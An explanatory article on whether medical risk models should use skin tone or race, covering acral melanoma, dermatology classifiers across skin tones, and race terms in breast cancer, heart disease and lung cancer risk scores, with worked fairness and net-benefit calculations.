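Acral lentiginous melanoma, which grows on the palms, on the soles and under the nails, is almost as common in Black people as in White people. Sunlight may not contribute to it. *Acral lentiginous melanoma incidence by sex, race, ethnicity, and stage* (2023) reports yearly rates of 2.3 per million among non-Hispanic White people, 1.8 among non-Hispanic Black people and 2.8 among Hispanic White people. The non-Hispanic White rate is about 1.3 times the non-Hispanic Black rate, while the White-to-Black ratio for lifetime risk of all melanomas is about 30.

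Because other melanomas are rare in Black people, the acral form makes up a much larger share of their cases. Culp and Lunsford found that, among melanomas of a known type, it accounted for 46% in Black patients and 2% in White patients. The 46% is uncertain because registries had not recorded the type for nearly two thirds of the Black patients.

A risk model that uses skin tone therefore also needs to include the lesion's location. Dark skin should greatly reduce the estimated risk for a mole on the back, but not for a patch on the sole. A model that applied the same reduction everywhere would underestimate the risk of acral melanoma in people with dark skin, for whom it is the most typical form of melanoma. The probability that a given patch is cancer can't be determined from incidence rates alone, because it also depends on how many harmless patches people have. MDedge, a medical news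 site, notes that benign pigmentation in people with dark skin makes early acral melanoma harder to recognise.

### Stage at diagnosis and survival

Black patients with melanoma are more likely to die of it than White patients. The table shows Culp and Lunsford's figures for non-Hispanic patients. The stage data cover 2011–2015, and the survival data cover 2001–2014.

| Stage at diagnosis | Share of Black patients | Share of White patients | Five-year survival, Black | Five-year survival, White |
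|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised | 55% | 78% | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| Regional spread | 18% | 9% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| Distant spread | 16% | 5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |
| All, including unknown stage | 100% | 100% | 66.2% | 90.1% |

Later diagnosis explains about half of the survival gap. If Black patients were diagnosed at the same stages as White patients but kept their own survival rate at each stage, about 79% would survive five years. This calculation leaves out patients whose stage was unknown.

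Later diagnosis may also explain some of the remaining gap, because even localised tumours vary in thickness. In *Distinct presentation of melanoma in Black patients* (2024), which covers cancers without distant spread, 27% of Black patients had tumours in the two thickest categories, compared with 8% of White patients. Treatment may differ too. MDedge cites research in which Black patients waited longer for surgery after diagnosis, even after allowing for insurance and stage. Doctors' low expectation of melanoma in Black patients cannot explain this delay, because the melanoma had already been diagnosed.

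The gap in deaths between the groups is smaller than the gap in cases. Applying the survival rates above to the lifetime risks suggests that about 3 in 1,000 White people and 0.3 in 1,000 Black people die within five years of a melanoma diagnosis, a ratio of about nine. More frequent skin checks among White people could account for part of the thirtyfold gap in cases, since checks can find tumours that would never have become dangerous, but a large difference remains.

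### The same test at two base rates

Suppose a melanoma test has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity in two groups. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, so the false positive rate is 20%. The base rate of melanoma is 2% in one group and 0.1% in the other. These figures are illustrative, but the gap in base rates is similar to the one between White and Black Americans.

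| Per 10,000 people | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Have melanoma | 200 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Missed | 20 | 1 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,960 | 1,998 |
| Positive calls that are right (PPV) | 8.4% | 0.45% |

The test satisfies equalized odds exactly. It also comes close to demographic parity, flagging 21.4% of one group and 20.1% of the other. These rates are close because the test is poor and nearly all its flags are false alarms. A perfect test would flag only 2% of the first group and 0.1% of the second.

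To be calibrated within each group, software must assign a different risk to a positive result in each group. If it reported a risk of 8.4% for every flagged person, it would overstate the risk in the low-rate group nearly nineteenfold. If doctors did a biopsy after every positive result, they would do about 12 for each melanoma in the high-rate group and about 220 in the low-rate group.

For the test to have the same PPV in the low-rate group without losing sensitivity, its false positive rate in that group would need to be about 1%. By Bayes' rule, an image from the low-rate group has to provide about 20 times as much evidence of melanoma to produce the same predicted risk. In practice, a calibrated model with a single risk threshold would therefore miss a larger share of that group's cancers, as with breast cancer in men.

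The resulting difference in sensitivity would violate equal opportunity. A lower risk threshold for Black patients would be defensible if early diagnosis helped them much more, but five-year survival is about 33 percentage points higher for localised than for regional disease in both groups. This comparison is a crude measure of the benefit of early diagnosis, but it gives no reason to think that the benefit is many times larger for Black patients.

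### How a low base rate can delay diagnosis

Screening everyone would be an inefficient way to find these cancers earlier. The ASCO Post's *skin cancer screenings and melanoma outcomes among racial and ethnic minority patients* reports on 60,680 patients, of whom 12,738 were screened for skin cancer. Eight patients developed melanoma over five years, and screening found only one of the cases. The researchers conclude that finding one melanoma takes more than 12,000 screenings in minority patients and 373 in White patients. The estimate for minority patients is very imprecise because it is based on one case, but even the low end of its statistical range, about 2,300, is six times the figure for White patients.

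The low base rate is misleading when a doctor applies it to someone with a suspicious lesion. Like a man with a breast lump, a Black patient with a growing dark patch on the sole has a much higher risk than their group's average. According to UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, the rarity of melanoma in Black people puts them at greater risk of a late diagnosis. Neither patients nor health workers expect it, according to MDedge. A patient may therefore delay seeking help, and a doctor may not examine the feet.

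Missed cancers also distort the data. As with undiagnosed diabetes, a model trained on doctors' records would underestimate the risk.

Doctors may also find malignant lesions harder to recognise in dark skin. The Hospitalist describes a survey in which 113 dermatologists, including trainees, looked at photographs of ten growths and ten inflammatory conditions, each in lighter and darker skin. MDedge reports that they were more likely to biopsy benign growths in darker skin than in lighter skin, and less likely to biopsy malignant ones. Expecting cancer less often in darker skin would by itself reduce biopsies of both, so this pattern suggests that the dermatologists had more trouble telling benign and malignant growths apart in darker skin.

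*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* found a similar pattern in a larger group of dermatologists. When the photograph showed dark skin, they were less likely to recommend a biopsy for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer, and more likely to recommend one for atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema.

### Which lesions reach the classifier

Classifiers learn from lesions that someone chose to photograph and, often, that a doctor chose to biopsy. Among these lesions, the difference in cancer risk between skin-tone groups can be much smaller than it is in the population. Suppose doctors biopsy the lesions that they think have at least a 10% chance of being cancer. They will biopsy far fewer lesions in the low-risk group, but those lesions will also meet that threshold. The share of biopsies that find cancer may then be similar in both groups.

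The datasets fit this explanation. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) used a public archive of lesions with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. Its published accuracy figures imply that 38 of the 92 lesions (41%) from patients with the darkest skin were malignant. In each of the four lighter groups, 48 of 92 were malignant, but the sampling probably fixed this number, since the counts are identical. The malignant lesions also include cancers other than melanoma. Even so, 41% is far higher than the risk of melanoma among people with dark skin in the general population.

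The results published in *Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) imply that 79 of 107 lesions in lighter skin (74%) and 19 of 58 in darker skin (33%) were malignant in a test set from Bogotá. The ratio of these two rates is 2.3, far below the ratio of melanoma rates between lighter and darker skin in the population.

How lesions are selected affects how much accuracy a model loses without skin tone. In an archive where cancer is about equally common in every group, skin tone barely helps predict whether a lesion is malignant, so removing it reduces accuracy only slightly. But if the same model runs in a phone app that people use to photograph every mole, cancer rates will again differ by skin tone, as they do in the population. The model will overstate risk for nearly everyone, probably by the largest factor for people with dark skin.

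### Classifier results by skin tone

*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022), an influential early test, used 656 photographs of biopsied lesions. According to *DDI-CoCo* (2024), 208 show skin type I or II, 241 type III or IV, and 207 type V or VI. The leading models of the time and dermatologists both performed worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. Further training on these images closed the models' gap between light and dark skin, which suggests that the photographs of dark skin contained enough information but the models had not learned to use it.

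Later results are mixed. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher for Fitzpatrick types I to III than for types IV to VI. Weir and colleagues ran an open-source melanoma classifier on 587 lesions that dermatologists considered benign. Average risk scores were higher for the two darkest Monk shades in the sample, which could mean more false alarms, though only 38 lesions had those shades. The differences were less clear when the researchers grouped the lesions by Fitzpatrick type, so the choice of scale can hide differences between skin tones.

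Frederickson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in December 2025, and found no systematic decline in accuracy on darker skin. From dermoscopic images alone, it correctly classified 63% of lesions as malignant or benign in the darkest group and 55% in the lightest. But it flagged 61% of lesions as malignant in the darkest group and 42% in the lightest. Its sensitivity was 79% in the darkest group and 48% in the lightest, and its specificity was 52% and 64%, so it was far from satisfying equalized odds. Similar accuracy between groups also means little here because the model was close to guessing in most of them, with an overall accuracy of 56% on a set in which half the lesions were malignant.

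### The precision gap in Bogotá

Morales-Forero and colleagues trained five image classifiers on HAM10000, a widely used archive from Austria and Australia, and tested them on the Bogotá lesions. Their most accurate model, ResNet50, had a precision (the machine-learning term for PPV) of 89.7% in lighter skin and 48.4% in darker skin. In the paper's introduction, they interpret the lower precision as a greater risk of mistaking cancers for benign lesions, but that risk depends on sensitivity.

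Precision would differ between the groups even if the model recognised cancer equally well in both, because 74% of the lighter-skin lesions were malignant and only 33% of the darker-skin lesions were. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity as in lighter skin but only 33% of lesions were malignant, its precision would be about 60%. The different share of malignant lesions therefore explains about 30 of the 41 percentage points in the precision gap, and worse recognition in darker skin explains the other 12 (figures are rounded). Doing the calculation in the opposite order, with the error rates from darker skin and 74% of lesions malignant, gives a precision of 84% and leaves only about 5 points for worse recognition. Depending on the order, the different share of malignant lesions accounts for between 70% and 90% of the gap.

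VGG-16, another of the five models, is a more extreme example. It flagged 102 of the 107 lighter-skin lesions and 57 of the 58 darker-skin ones, so it hardly distinguished between benign and malignant lesions. Its precision was 75.5% in lighter skin and 31.6% in darker skin, close to the shares of malignant lesions in the two groups. A precision gap this large can therefore arise without any difference in how well a model recognizes malignant lesions in the two groups.

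ResNet50 may still recognise cancer less well in darker skin. It missed 4 of 19 cancers in darker skin, compared with 9 of 79 in lighter skin. It also wrongly flagged 41% of benign lesions in darker skin and 29% in lighter skin. Its AUC was 78% in darker skin and 88% in lighter skin. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a test with only 19 cancers in darker skin could easily miss a serious problem.

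### Suppressing skin tone or using it

Researchers have tried both removing skin tone from classifiers and giving them more information about it. In *LesionTABE*, Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu (2026) combined adversarial removal of skin tone with LesionCLIP, an image model already trained on a large collection of skin images and text. They trained the system on one set of photographs and tested it on another. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from about 68% for an ordinary network to 71.8%. Their fairness score, which compares the worst-served skin type with the best-served and equals 1 if there is no gap, rose from 0.42 to 0.56.

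Part of the improvement came from switching to LesionCLIP, which raised the fairness score to 0.47 even without adversarial removal of skin tone. The test set contained only six malignant lesions from people with skin types V and VI, including one from type VI, so one more correct answer would raise sensitivity for this group by 17 percentage points. Mexia Diaz and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for each skin type, so it is unclear whether patients with dark skin benefited.

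Shah and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained a separate model for each of three skin tone groups. They compared these with a single model trained on equal numbers of images from each group. Each model had 165 training images, about half of them malignant. The table shows the average AUC over 20 runs.

| Fitzpatrick types | One balanced model | Model for that group |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | 83% | 87% |
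| III–IV | 86% | 89% |
| V–VI | 93% | 93% |

The group-specific models performed better than the balanced model for patients with lighter skin and about as well for those with the darkest skin, for whom the balanced model already worked best. Only the gain for types I and II was statistically significant. Calibration error fell from 21% to 17% for types I and II but was almost unchanged for types V and VI, at 13% and 14%. Half of the test lesions were malignant, so these errors don't show how well the models would be calibrated in a clinic.

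The experiment removes one of the main obstacles to separate models, a shortage of training images. Each model was trained on the same amount of data, so the model for types V and VI had three times as many images of dark skin as the balanced model. In a real archive, a separate model for dark skin would have far fewer images than a shared one and might overfit. The malignant images from the larger of the two datasets were also all basal or squamous cell carcinomas, which are different skin cancers, so the results provide little evidence about melanoma.

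*Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes FairMoE, a system meant to avoid the shortage of data. Each layer of the network contains two "experts", one mainly for lighter skin and one mainly for darker skin. A small routing network learns from skin tone labels which expert to use, and sends images of intermediate tones to either one. Both experts can therefore learn from some of the other group's images. The task was to distinguish 114 skin conditions, and the table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity.

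| Method | Approach | Types IV–VI | Types I–III |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary training | 49.0% | 44.9% |
| FairAdaBN | Changes the normalisation layers | 46.9% | 43.5% |
| FairQuantize | Simplifies parts that contribute to the gap | 48.0% | 44.8% |
| SCP-FairPrune | Removes parts that contribute to the gap | 49.0% | 46.9% |
| DomainIndep | A classifier for each group, with shared features | 49.2% | 45.9% |
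| FairMoE | Experts for each group | 52.2% | 48.6% |

FairMoE had the highest scores in both groups, so patients in either group would do better with it, although SCP-FairPrune had the smallest difference between groups (2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for FairMoE). Some of FairMoE's advantage may come from its larger network, which contains two copies of each main layer. Every method scored higher on darker skin in this dataset, contrary to the usual assumption that classifiers work better on lighter skin. None of the three mitigation studies measured whether the changes improved biopsy decisions or lengthened survival.

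Another option is to train one model but give more weight to images with rare skin tones. In *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) do this on a continuous scale, which avoids drawing boundaries between skin types, and report that it works better than weighting by broad category. However, they estimate tone from the pixels of dermoscopic images, and in Weir and colleagues' study this method hardly agreed with the colorimeter. Some images may therefore get extra weight because of unusual lighting rather than a rare skin tone.

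## Race in a model of advanced breast cancer

Black and White women in the United States have similar risks of invasive breast cancer, but Black women who have regular mammograms are about twice as likely as White women to be diagnosed with advanced breast cancer. The reasons for this difference are less clear than those for the differences by sex or skin tone. Race is a proxy here for several possible causes, some biological and some the result of worse care.

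*Cumulative Advanced Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model Developed in a Screening Mammography* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American mammography registries. The model estimates the chance that a woman aged 40 to 74 will develop advanced breast cancer within six years if she has a mammogram every year (annual screening) or every two years (biennial screening). Its inputs are age, race and ethnicity, body mass index, breast density, previous biopsies, and breast cancer in a mother, sister or daughter. The model has separate equations for women before and after menopause and for each screening interval.

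The estimate can inform how often a woman has a mammogram and whether she adds another scan, such as MRI or ultrasound. About 69% of women have a low or average risk with either annual or biennial screening, and Kerlikowske and colleagues suggest biennial screening for them. Another 12% have an intermediate risk with biennial screening but an average risk with annual screening, so they might choose annual mammograms. The remaining 17% have an intermediate or high risk on either schedule and might consider an extra scan. However, in randomised trials, annual screening caused almost twice as many false alarms and benign biopsies as biennial screening and reduced deaths by a similar amount.

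Race can change the advice a woman gets by changing her risk category. In *Advanced Versus Invasive Breast Cancer Risk in a Screening Population*, Sprague, Gard and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 55-year-old woman with obesity, dense breasts and no family history, who has biennial mammograms. Her six-year risk of advanced breast cancer is 0.75% if she is Black, which counts as high. It is 0.49% if she is White and 0.44% if she is Hispanic, which both count as intermediate.

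### Results without race

Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, refitted the equations without race, using the same data as before. The data cover 931,186 women, about 3.3 million mammograms and 1,870 advanced cancers. After refitting, the other inputs may compensate for the missing one. For example, body mass index could carry some of the same information as race, because overweight is more common among Black women.

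The other inputs made up for only part of the loss. In the table, a ratio of 0.61 means the race-free model predicted 61 cancers for every 100 that occurred. The last two columns show the change from the race-aware to the race-free model, and the last column is for annual screening.

| Group | Predicted/observed without race, annual | Predicted/observed without race, biennial | AUC | Women at intermediate or high risk |
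|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.28 | 1.10 | 65.8% → 66.4% | 3.4% → 10.2% |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.74 | 65.3% → 65.6% | 58.5% → 24.1% |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | 1.14 | 66.6% → 66.3% | 16.3% → 13.8% |
| Other or multiple races | 0.82 | 0.99 | 67.9% → 69.5% | 27.9% → 17.0% |
| White | 1.08 | 1.02 | 68.4% → 68.2% | 14.5% → 18.9% |

The overall AUC fell only from 68.2% to 67.7%. Someone who looked at that figure alone would conclude that race hardly mattered.

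The published confidence intervals for the ratios seem to contain an error. Under annual screening, the interval for White women, who had 736 advanced cancers, is wider than the one for women of other or multiple races, who had only 22. The intervals match a calculation that treats every group as a tenth of all mammograms, which is about right for Black and Asian women but wrong for the others. With the actual number of cancers, the ratio of 0.61 for Black women has an interval of about 0.5 to 0.7, so chance cannot explain the underestimate. The ratio of 0.82 for women of other or multiple races has an interval of about 0.6 to 1.4, which is compatible with accurate prediction.

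### Why the AUC hardly moved

In each equation, the race term adds the same amount to every Black woman's log odds. Removing it lowers all their risks but barely changes how they rank, so the AUC among Black women stays about the same.

The overall AUC also includes comparisons between women of different races, but the race term's effects on those comparisons partly cancel out. Under annual screening, about half of the pairs of one woman with advanced cancer and one without are of the same racial group. The race term helps the model rank the woman with cancer higher in another 16% of pairs, where only she is Black, but makes a wrong ranking more likely in the 7% where only the woman without cancer is Black.

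Decisions depend on the level of predicted risk as well as on how patients rank. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the median predicted risk under annual screening fell from 0.577% to 0.366% when race was removed from the model. Among those who did not, it fell from 0.438% to 0.265%. The women with advanced cancer still had higher scores, and the AUC measures only this ranking. But the threshold for intermediate risk is about 0.38%, so their median risk fell from well above the threshold to just below it.

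### Cancers found and false alarms

With race in the model, 75.3% of Black women's advanced cancers under annual screening occurred in women whom the model had classed as at intermediate or high risk. Without race, the share was 47.5%. For Asian women, removing race raised the share from 6.1% to 16.7%. Without race, therefore, about 53 fewer of the 192 advanced cancers in Black women, and about eight more of the 72 in Asian women, occurred in women classed as at intermediate or high risk.

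Most women flagged as above the threshold never develop advanced cancer, and the race-aware model flags many more Black women. At the observed annual rates, about five in 1,000 Black women would develop advanced cancer over six years. The race-aware model flags 585 of the 1,000, including nearly four of those five. The race-free model flags 241, including two or three of the five. The race-aware model flags about 250 more Black women for each additional advanced cancer among those flagged. For Asian women, the race-free model flags about 360 more women for each additional cancer, but this estimate is very uncertain because it depends on so few cases.

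A flag is only a suggestion to consider more screening. Kerlikowske and colleagues did not measure how many flagged women would accept the extra screening, how many cancers it would find earlier, or how much harm it would cause.

Whether removing race makes the model fairer depends on the fairness criterion. Removing it narrows the gap in sensitivity between Black and Asian women from 69 percentage points to 31 and brings the shares of women flagged closer together. The race-free model is therefore fairer to these two groups by equal opportunity and demographic parity. However, it is much worse by calibration within groups, and the sensitivity gap narrows mainly because the model misses more cancers in Black women.

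Kerlikowske and colleagues set each model's thresholds at the 75th and 95th percentiles of predicted risk in the combined sample of annual and biennial screeners, not by weighing benefits and harms. Each model therefore flags about a quarter of that sample, and removing race mostly changes who is flagged. Halving every woman's predicted risk would also halve the thresholds, so nobody would change category. Black women move down when race is removed because their predicted risks fall relative to other women's.

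This also means that flagging 58.5% of Black women doesn't show that all of them would benefit from more screening. If extra scans were worthwhile only for women in the high-risk category, 20% of Black women would qualify under the race-aware model and 5% under the race-free model.

### Calibration on the model's own data

The race-aware model's ratio of predicted to observed cancers was 1.00 in all five groups, on both screening schedules. This is unsurprising, because Kerlikowske and colleagues calculated the ratios on the same data they used to fit the model. They tested the model on data held back from fitting (cross-validation) only when calculating the AUC.

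Logistic regression, the method they used, guarantees this result. It chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most likely. If y is 1 for a woman with advanced cancer and 0 for a woman without, and p is her predicted risk, then the best coefficient for a racial group g satisfies

Σ (y − p) = 0, summed over the women in g.

The predicted risks in the group must therefore add up to its number of cancers. The ratio would also be 1.00 for groups assigned by coin toss, if the model had a term for them.

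The evidence for including race is the size of the race-free model's errors. That model underestimates Black women's risk by 39%, and nothing in the fitting process forces it to do so. The observed rate for Black women is based on 192 cancers, which makes it uncertain by about 14% either way, so the race-aware model would probably still be more accurate for Black women in a new but similar population. Women of other or multiple races had only 22 cancers, too few to tell whether the same is true for them.

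The racial gap could differ in another population. The 2022 paper says that the model needs external validation, which Sprague and colleagues could not provide because they drew their sample from the same data. Leggat-Barr, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Breast cancer risk level and prediction of tumor aggressiveness*, followed 11,915 women in San Francisco, but they tested an older consortium model that also uses race but predicts any invasive cancer, not advanced cancer specifically. It predicted 129 invasive cancers over five years, and 130 were observed. But women in the top quarter of risk for their age were not significantly more likely than others to develop advanced cancer. The study included only 40 advanced cancers, and only seven Black women developed invasive cancer of any stage, so it provides little evidence about race.

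The outcome a model predicts can matter as much as its inputs. Sprague and colleagues compared the advanced-cancer model with the consortium's current model of invasive cancer, and both use race. The advanced-cancer model put 67% of Black women and 29% of White women at intermediate or high risk under biennial screening. The invasive-cancer model put 32% of Black women and 40% of White women in those categories. A health service that used the invasive-cancer model to choose women for extra scans would select fewer than half as many Black women as one that used the advanced-cancer model.

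### What race stands for

Sprague and colleagues describe race as a social construct and think the higher risk of advanced cancer in Black women is probably due to triple-negative cancer. These tumours, which are more common in Black women, lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target. The definition of "advanced" partly reflects this difference, because the model predicts cancers of prognostic stage II or higher, and prognostic staging takes account of receptors as well as size and spread. Two tumours of the same size and spread can therefore be classed differently, one as advanced and the other not. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are All Prognostic Stage IB Breast Cancers Equivalent?*, note that stage IB includes both small triple-negative tumours that have not spread and hormone-positive tumours that have reached the lymph nodes.

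A risk model cannot use tumour type as an input because the type is unknown until a tumour exists, but genetic tests might predict it. AZoLifeSciences' *Ancestry-Specific Genetic Models Advance Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (2026) describes scores for women of African ancestry with AUCs of 61% to 64%, up from 56% to 58% for earlier scores. One score for triple-negative cancer uses only 162 genetic markers and has an AUC of about 63%. This is too low to clearly separate women at high risk from those at low risk, but the score can give different risks to different Black women, which a race term cannot do.

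Less frequent screening explains little of the racial difference in advanced breast cancer among women who are screened regularly. *Population Attributable Risk of Advanced-Stage Breast Cancer by Race and Ethnicity* (Kerlikowske 2023) attributes only about 2% of advanced cancers in these women to having mammograms every two years instead of every year. It attributes about 39% of advanced cancers in postmenopausal Black women to excess weight. The model includes body mass index, but this value was missing for 35% of annual mammograms, and the researchers estimated it from other information. If those estimates are poor, the race term may pick up some of the effect of weight.

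Delays after an abnormal mammogram are another possible cause. *Race Associated with Diagnostic Delays in Women with Abnormal Breast Cancer Screening* (Lawson, 2022) covers 45,186 women whose doctors had recommended a biopsy. Black women were 20% more likely than White women to have had no biopsy within 90 days. Differences between screening facilities accounted for nearly 30% of this excess.

Researchers have also estimated how much of the racial gap in stage at diagnosis comes from economic segregation and insurance. In Florida, *Racialized Economic Segregation and Insurance Disadvantage as Mediators of Racial Disparities* (2026) found advanced disease in 35.7% of Black women with breast cancer and 27.9% of White women. Segregation and insurance explained 2.3 percentage points of this 7.8-point gap, or 29%. They explained only about 8% of the gap in triple-negative cancer, according to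 CancerNetwork. An earlier study, reported by Physician's Weekly, attributed 45% to 47% of racial differences in locally advanced cancer to insurance.

These studies include women who had never had a mammogram, so insurance probably matters less among the regularly screened women in the consortium. Public insurance does not remove the gap either. In Canada, *Breast cancer incidence and mortality, by age, stage and molecular subtypes* found that 26.3% of breast cancers in Black women were diagnosed at stage III or IV, compared with 17.0% in White women.

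Measured causes could therefore replace part of what race contributes, but probably not all of it. Kerlikowske and colleagues suggest adding calcium deposits seen on mammograms, an index of social vulnerability and measurements that AI extracts from the images. They have not shown that a model with these inputs and no race term would be calibrated for Black women.

The cause of a high risk also affects what a doctor should do about it. If the cause is fast-growing tumours, more frequent screening or an extra scan might find them in time. But when the risk is high because a clinic takes three months to arrange a biopsy, an MRI scan there may only lead to another long wait. A race-aware model can estimate the risk correctly in both cases without showing which remedy would work.

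This is one reason to object to race-aware prediction even if the estimates are accurate. Another is that a racial category can combine groups with different risks. The study's Asian group seems to include Pacific Islander women, because it has exactly as many mammograms as the group that the 2022 paper calls "Asian/Pacific Islander". Pacific Islander women have an increased risk of advanced cancer, and a low estimate for the whole group could falsely reassure them. Race-aware models could also encourage belief in natural racial differences, a concern that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues raise about diabetes. Kerlikowske and colleagues reply that calibration is necessary for fairness, and that dropping race would hide the higher risk of the women most likely to develop advanced cancer. Removing race from the model also would not shorten the wait for a biopsy.

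### Race-free alternatives

Some models that don't use race predict breast cancer in general fairly well. One is the Tyrer-Cuzick model, which relies mainly on family history and hormonal factors. In a study of 90,967 women, reported by Physician's Weekly, it was well calibrated in most racial groups over about two decades, although it predicted a third more cancers in Hispanic women than occurred. Invasive cancer is easier to predict without race than advanced cancer is, because Black and White women have similar rates of invasive cancer.

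Newer models estimate risk from the mammogram itself. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that one of them, Mirai, had an AUC of 72% in Black women, 70% in White women and 69% in Asian and Hispanic women. Breast density alone had an AUC of 53% to 57%. *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model* (2025) tested another image-based model on 206,929 women in British Columbia. That model had an AUC of 78% overall and 77% in both East Asian and Indigenous women.

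Similar AUCs are weak evidence that a model can do without race, since the consortium's race-free model also ranked women about equally well in every group. According to an abstract on Cancer.fr, data on the calibration of image-based models are limited. epocrates' *AI mammogram risk scores outperform existing breast cancer tools* (2026) describes a ten-year image-based model. The 10% of women with its highest scores had 33% of the cancers that later developed, compared with 20% to 24% for Mirai, Tyrer-Cuzick and one of the consortium's models. This result measures how well the model ranks women by their risk of breast cancer in general, so it doesn't show whether an image-based model would be calibrated for advanced cancer in Black women.

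Doctors are starting to use such scores. According to Diagnostics World News, the 2026 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, advise women aged 35 and over to consider MRI if an image-based score puts their five-year risk above 1.7%. An urban safety-net clinic used Mirai to reduce delays. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) reports that the clinic offered women in the top 10% of risk an immediate reading of their mammogram and, if needed, further tests the same day.

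Other developers have added ethnicity to their models. Ficorella and Antoniou (2025), in *Adapting the BOADICEA breast and ovarian cancer risk models*, gave BOADICEA separate estimates for the main ethnic groups in the UK, because most of the data behind it had come from White Europeans. They adjusted the estimates of how common each risk factor is in each group and how strongly it affects risk. These adjustments can also change the ranking of women within a group, whereas the consortium's race term mainly raises or lowers a whole group's predicted risk.

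## Race in heart disease and lung cancer risk scores

The breast cancer study counted how many women changed risk category when the researchers removed race, but that count doesn't measure how much each change matters to the woman. Net benefit measures this by subtracting the harm of unnecessary interventions from the benefit of correct ones on a single scale. By this measure, including race in heart disease and lung cancer risk scores seems to improve predictions much more than it improves decisions, unless treatment is scarce.

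### Net benefit near the threshold

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, weigh burdens and benefits as in the diabetes example, but set the benefit of intervening at 1 for a person who has the disease or will get it. The cost of intervening then equals the threshold t, the risk at which a patient gains nothing either way. A correct intervention is therefore worth 1 − t, an unnecessary one costs t, and the average for a patient with risk r is

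r(1 − t) − (1 − r)t = r − t.

For years, American guidelines recommended statins when the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke reached 7.5%. At that threshold, treating someone who would otherwise have had a heart attack or stroke has a benefit of 0.925, and treating someone unnecessarily has a harm of 0.075, so one correct treatment makes up for about 12 unnecessary ones. If a model wrongly places a patient with an 8% risk below the threshold, the patient loses 0.08 − 0.075 = 0.005 on average, or about half a percent of the benefit of a correct treatment. A patient with a 20% risk would lose 25 times as much, but only a very large error would put that patient below 7.5%.

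### Three models with race averaged out

Coots and colleagues applied this measure to three decisions: whether to offer statins to prevent cardiovascular disease, drugs to prevent breast cancer, and CT scans to screen for lung cancer. For statins, they used the Pooled Cohort Equations, the standard American calculator at the time, on adults aged 40 to 79 who had never taken statins and had no history of cardiovascular disease. For breast cancer, they used the National Cancer Institute's Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool on women aged 35 and over. Both samples came from the national health survey that also supplied the diabetes data. The breast cancer results are the roughest of the three because the survey didn't record family history of the disease, so the researchers assigned it at random using national rates for each racial group.

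For lung cancer, the researchers used the institute's Lung Cancer Risk Assessment Tool on about 54,000 participants in a screening trial. About 90% were White, so they reweighted the sample to match Americans aged 40 to 80 in age, sex and race.

They did not refit the models without race. Instead they calculated each person's risk several times, changing only the race, and took a weighted average:

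race-free risk = Σ (risk if the person belonged to group g) × (chance of belonging to g, given the other inputs).

Suppose a patient's risk is 7% by the equation for White people and 9% by the equation for Black people, and that 10% of people with the same other inputs are Black and the rest are White. The race-free risk is 7.2%, which is 0.2 percentage points too high for a White patient and 1.8 points too low for a Black patient.

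The actual results followed this pattern. Race-free models underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer. They overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer, and Hispanic people's risk of lung cancer. Estimates for White people hardly changed. The table shows how this affected decisions, and its fourth column compares the race-free model with never intervening.

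| Intervention | Risk threshold | Same recommendation with and without race | Net benefit of race-free model per 10,000 people | Extra net benefit from using race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins | 7.5% in ten years | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% in five years | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT scans for lung cancer | 2.0% in five years | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Using race adds about 0.5% to the net benefit of the heart disease model, 1% to that of the lung cancer model and 4% to that of the breast cancer model. Most people get the same recommendation with or without race, and those who don't have risks close to the threshold. Dividing the extra net benefit by the share of people whose recommendation changed gives their average distance from the threshold, which is about 1 percentage point of risk for heart disease, 0.35 for lung cancer and 0.16 for breast cancer.

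The gains are larger in the groups whose estimates are worst without race. Black people gain most in heart disease, Hispanic people in lung cancer and Asian people in breast cancer, but no group gains more than 17 per 10,000. Across 50 million people, even an average gain of 2.0 per 10,000 equals the benefit of treating 10,000 people who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke, although statins prevent only some of those events.

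The earlier paper *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) came to a similar conclusion about diabetes. If a screening test costs $100 in money and inconvenience, using race is worth about $1.50 per person. It is worth nearly $8 per Asian person, because the race-free model underestimates their risk the most. It is worth almost nothing per Black or Hispanic person, because most of them are well above the screening threshold under either model.

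### When treatment is scarce

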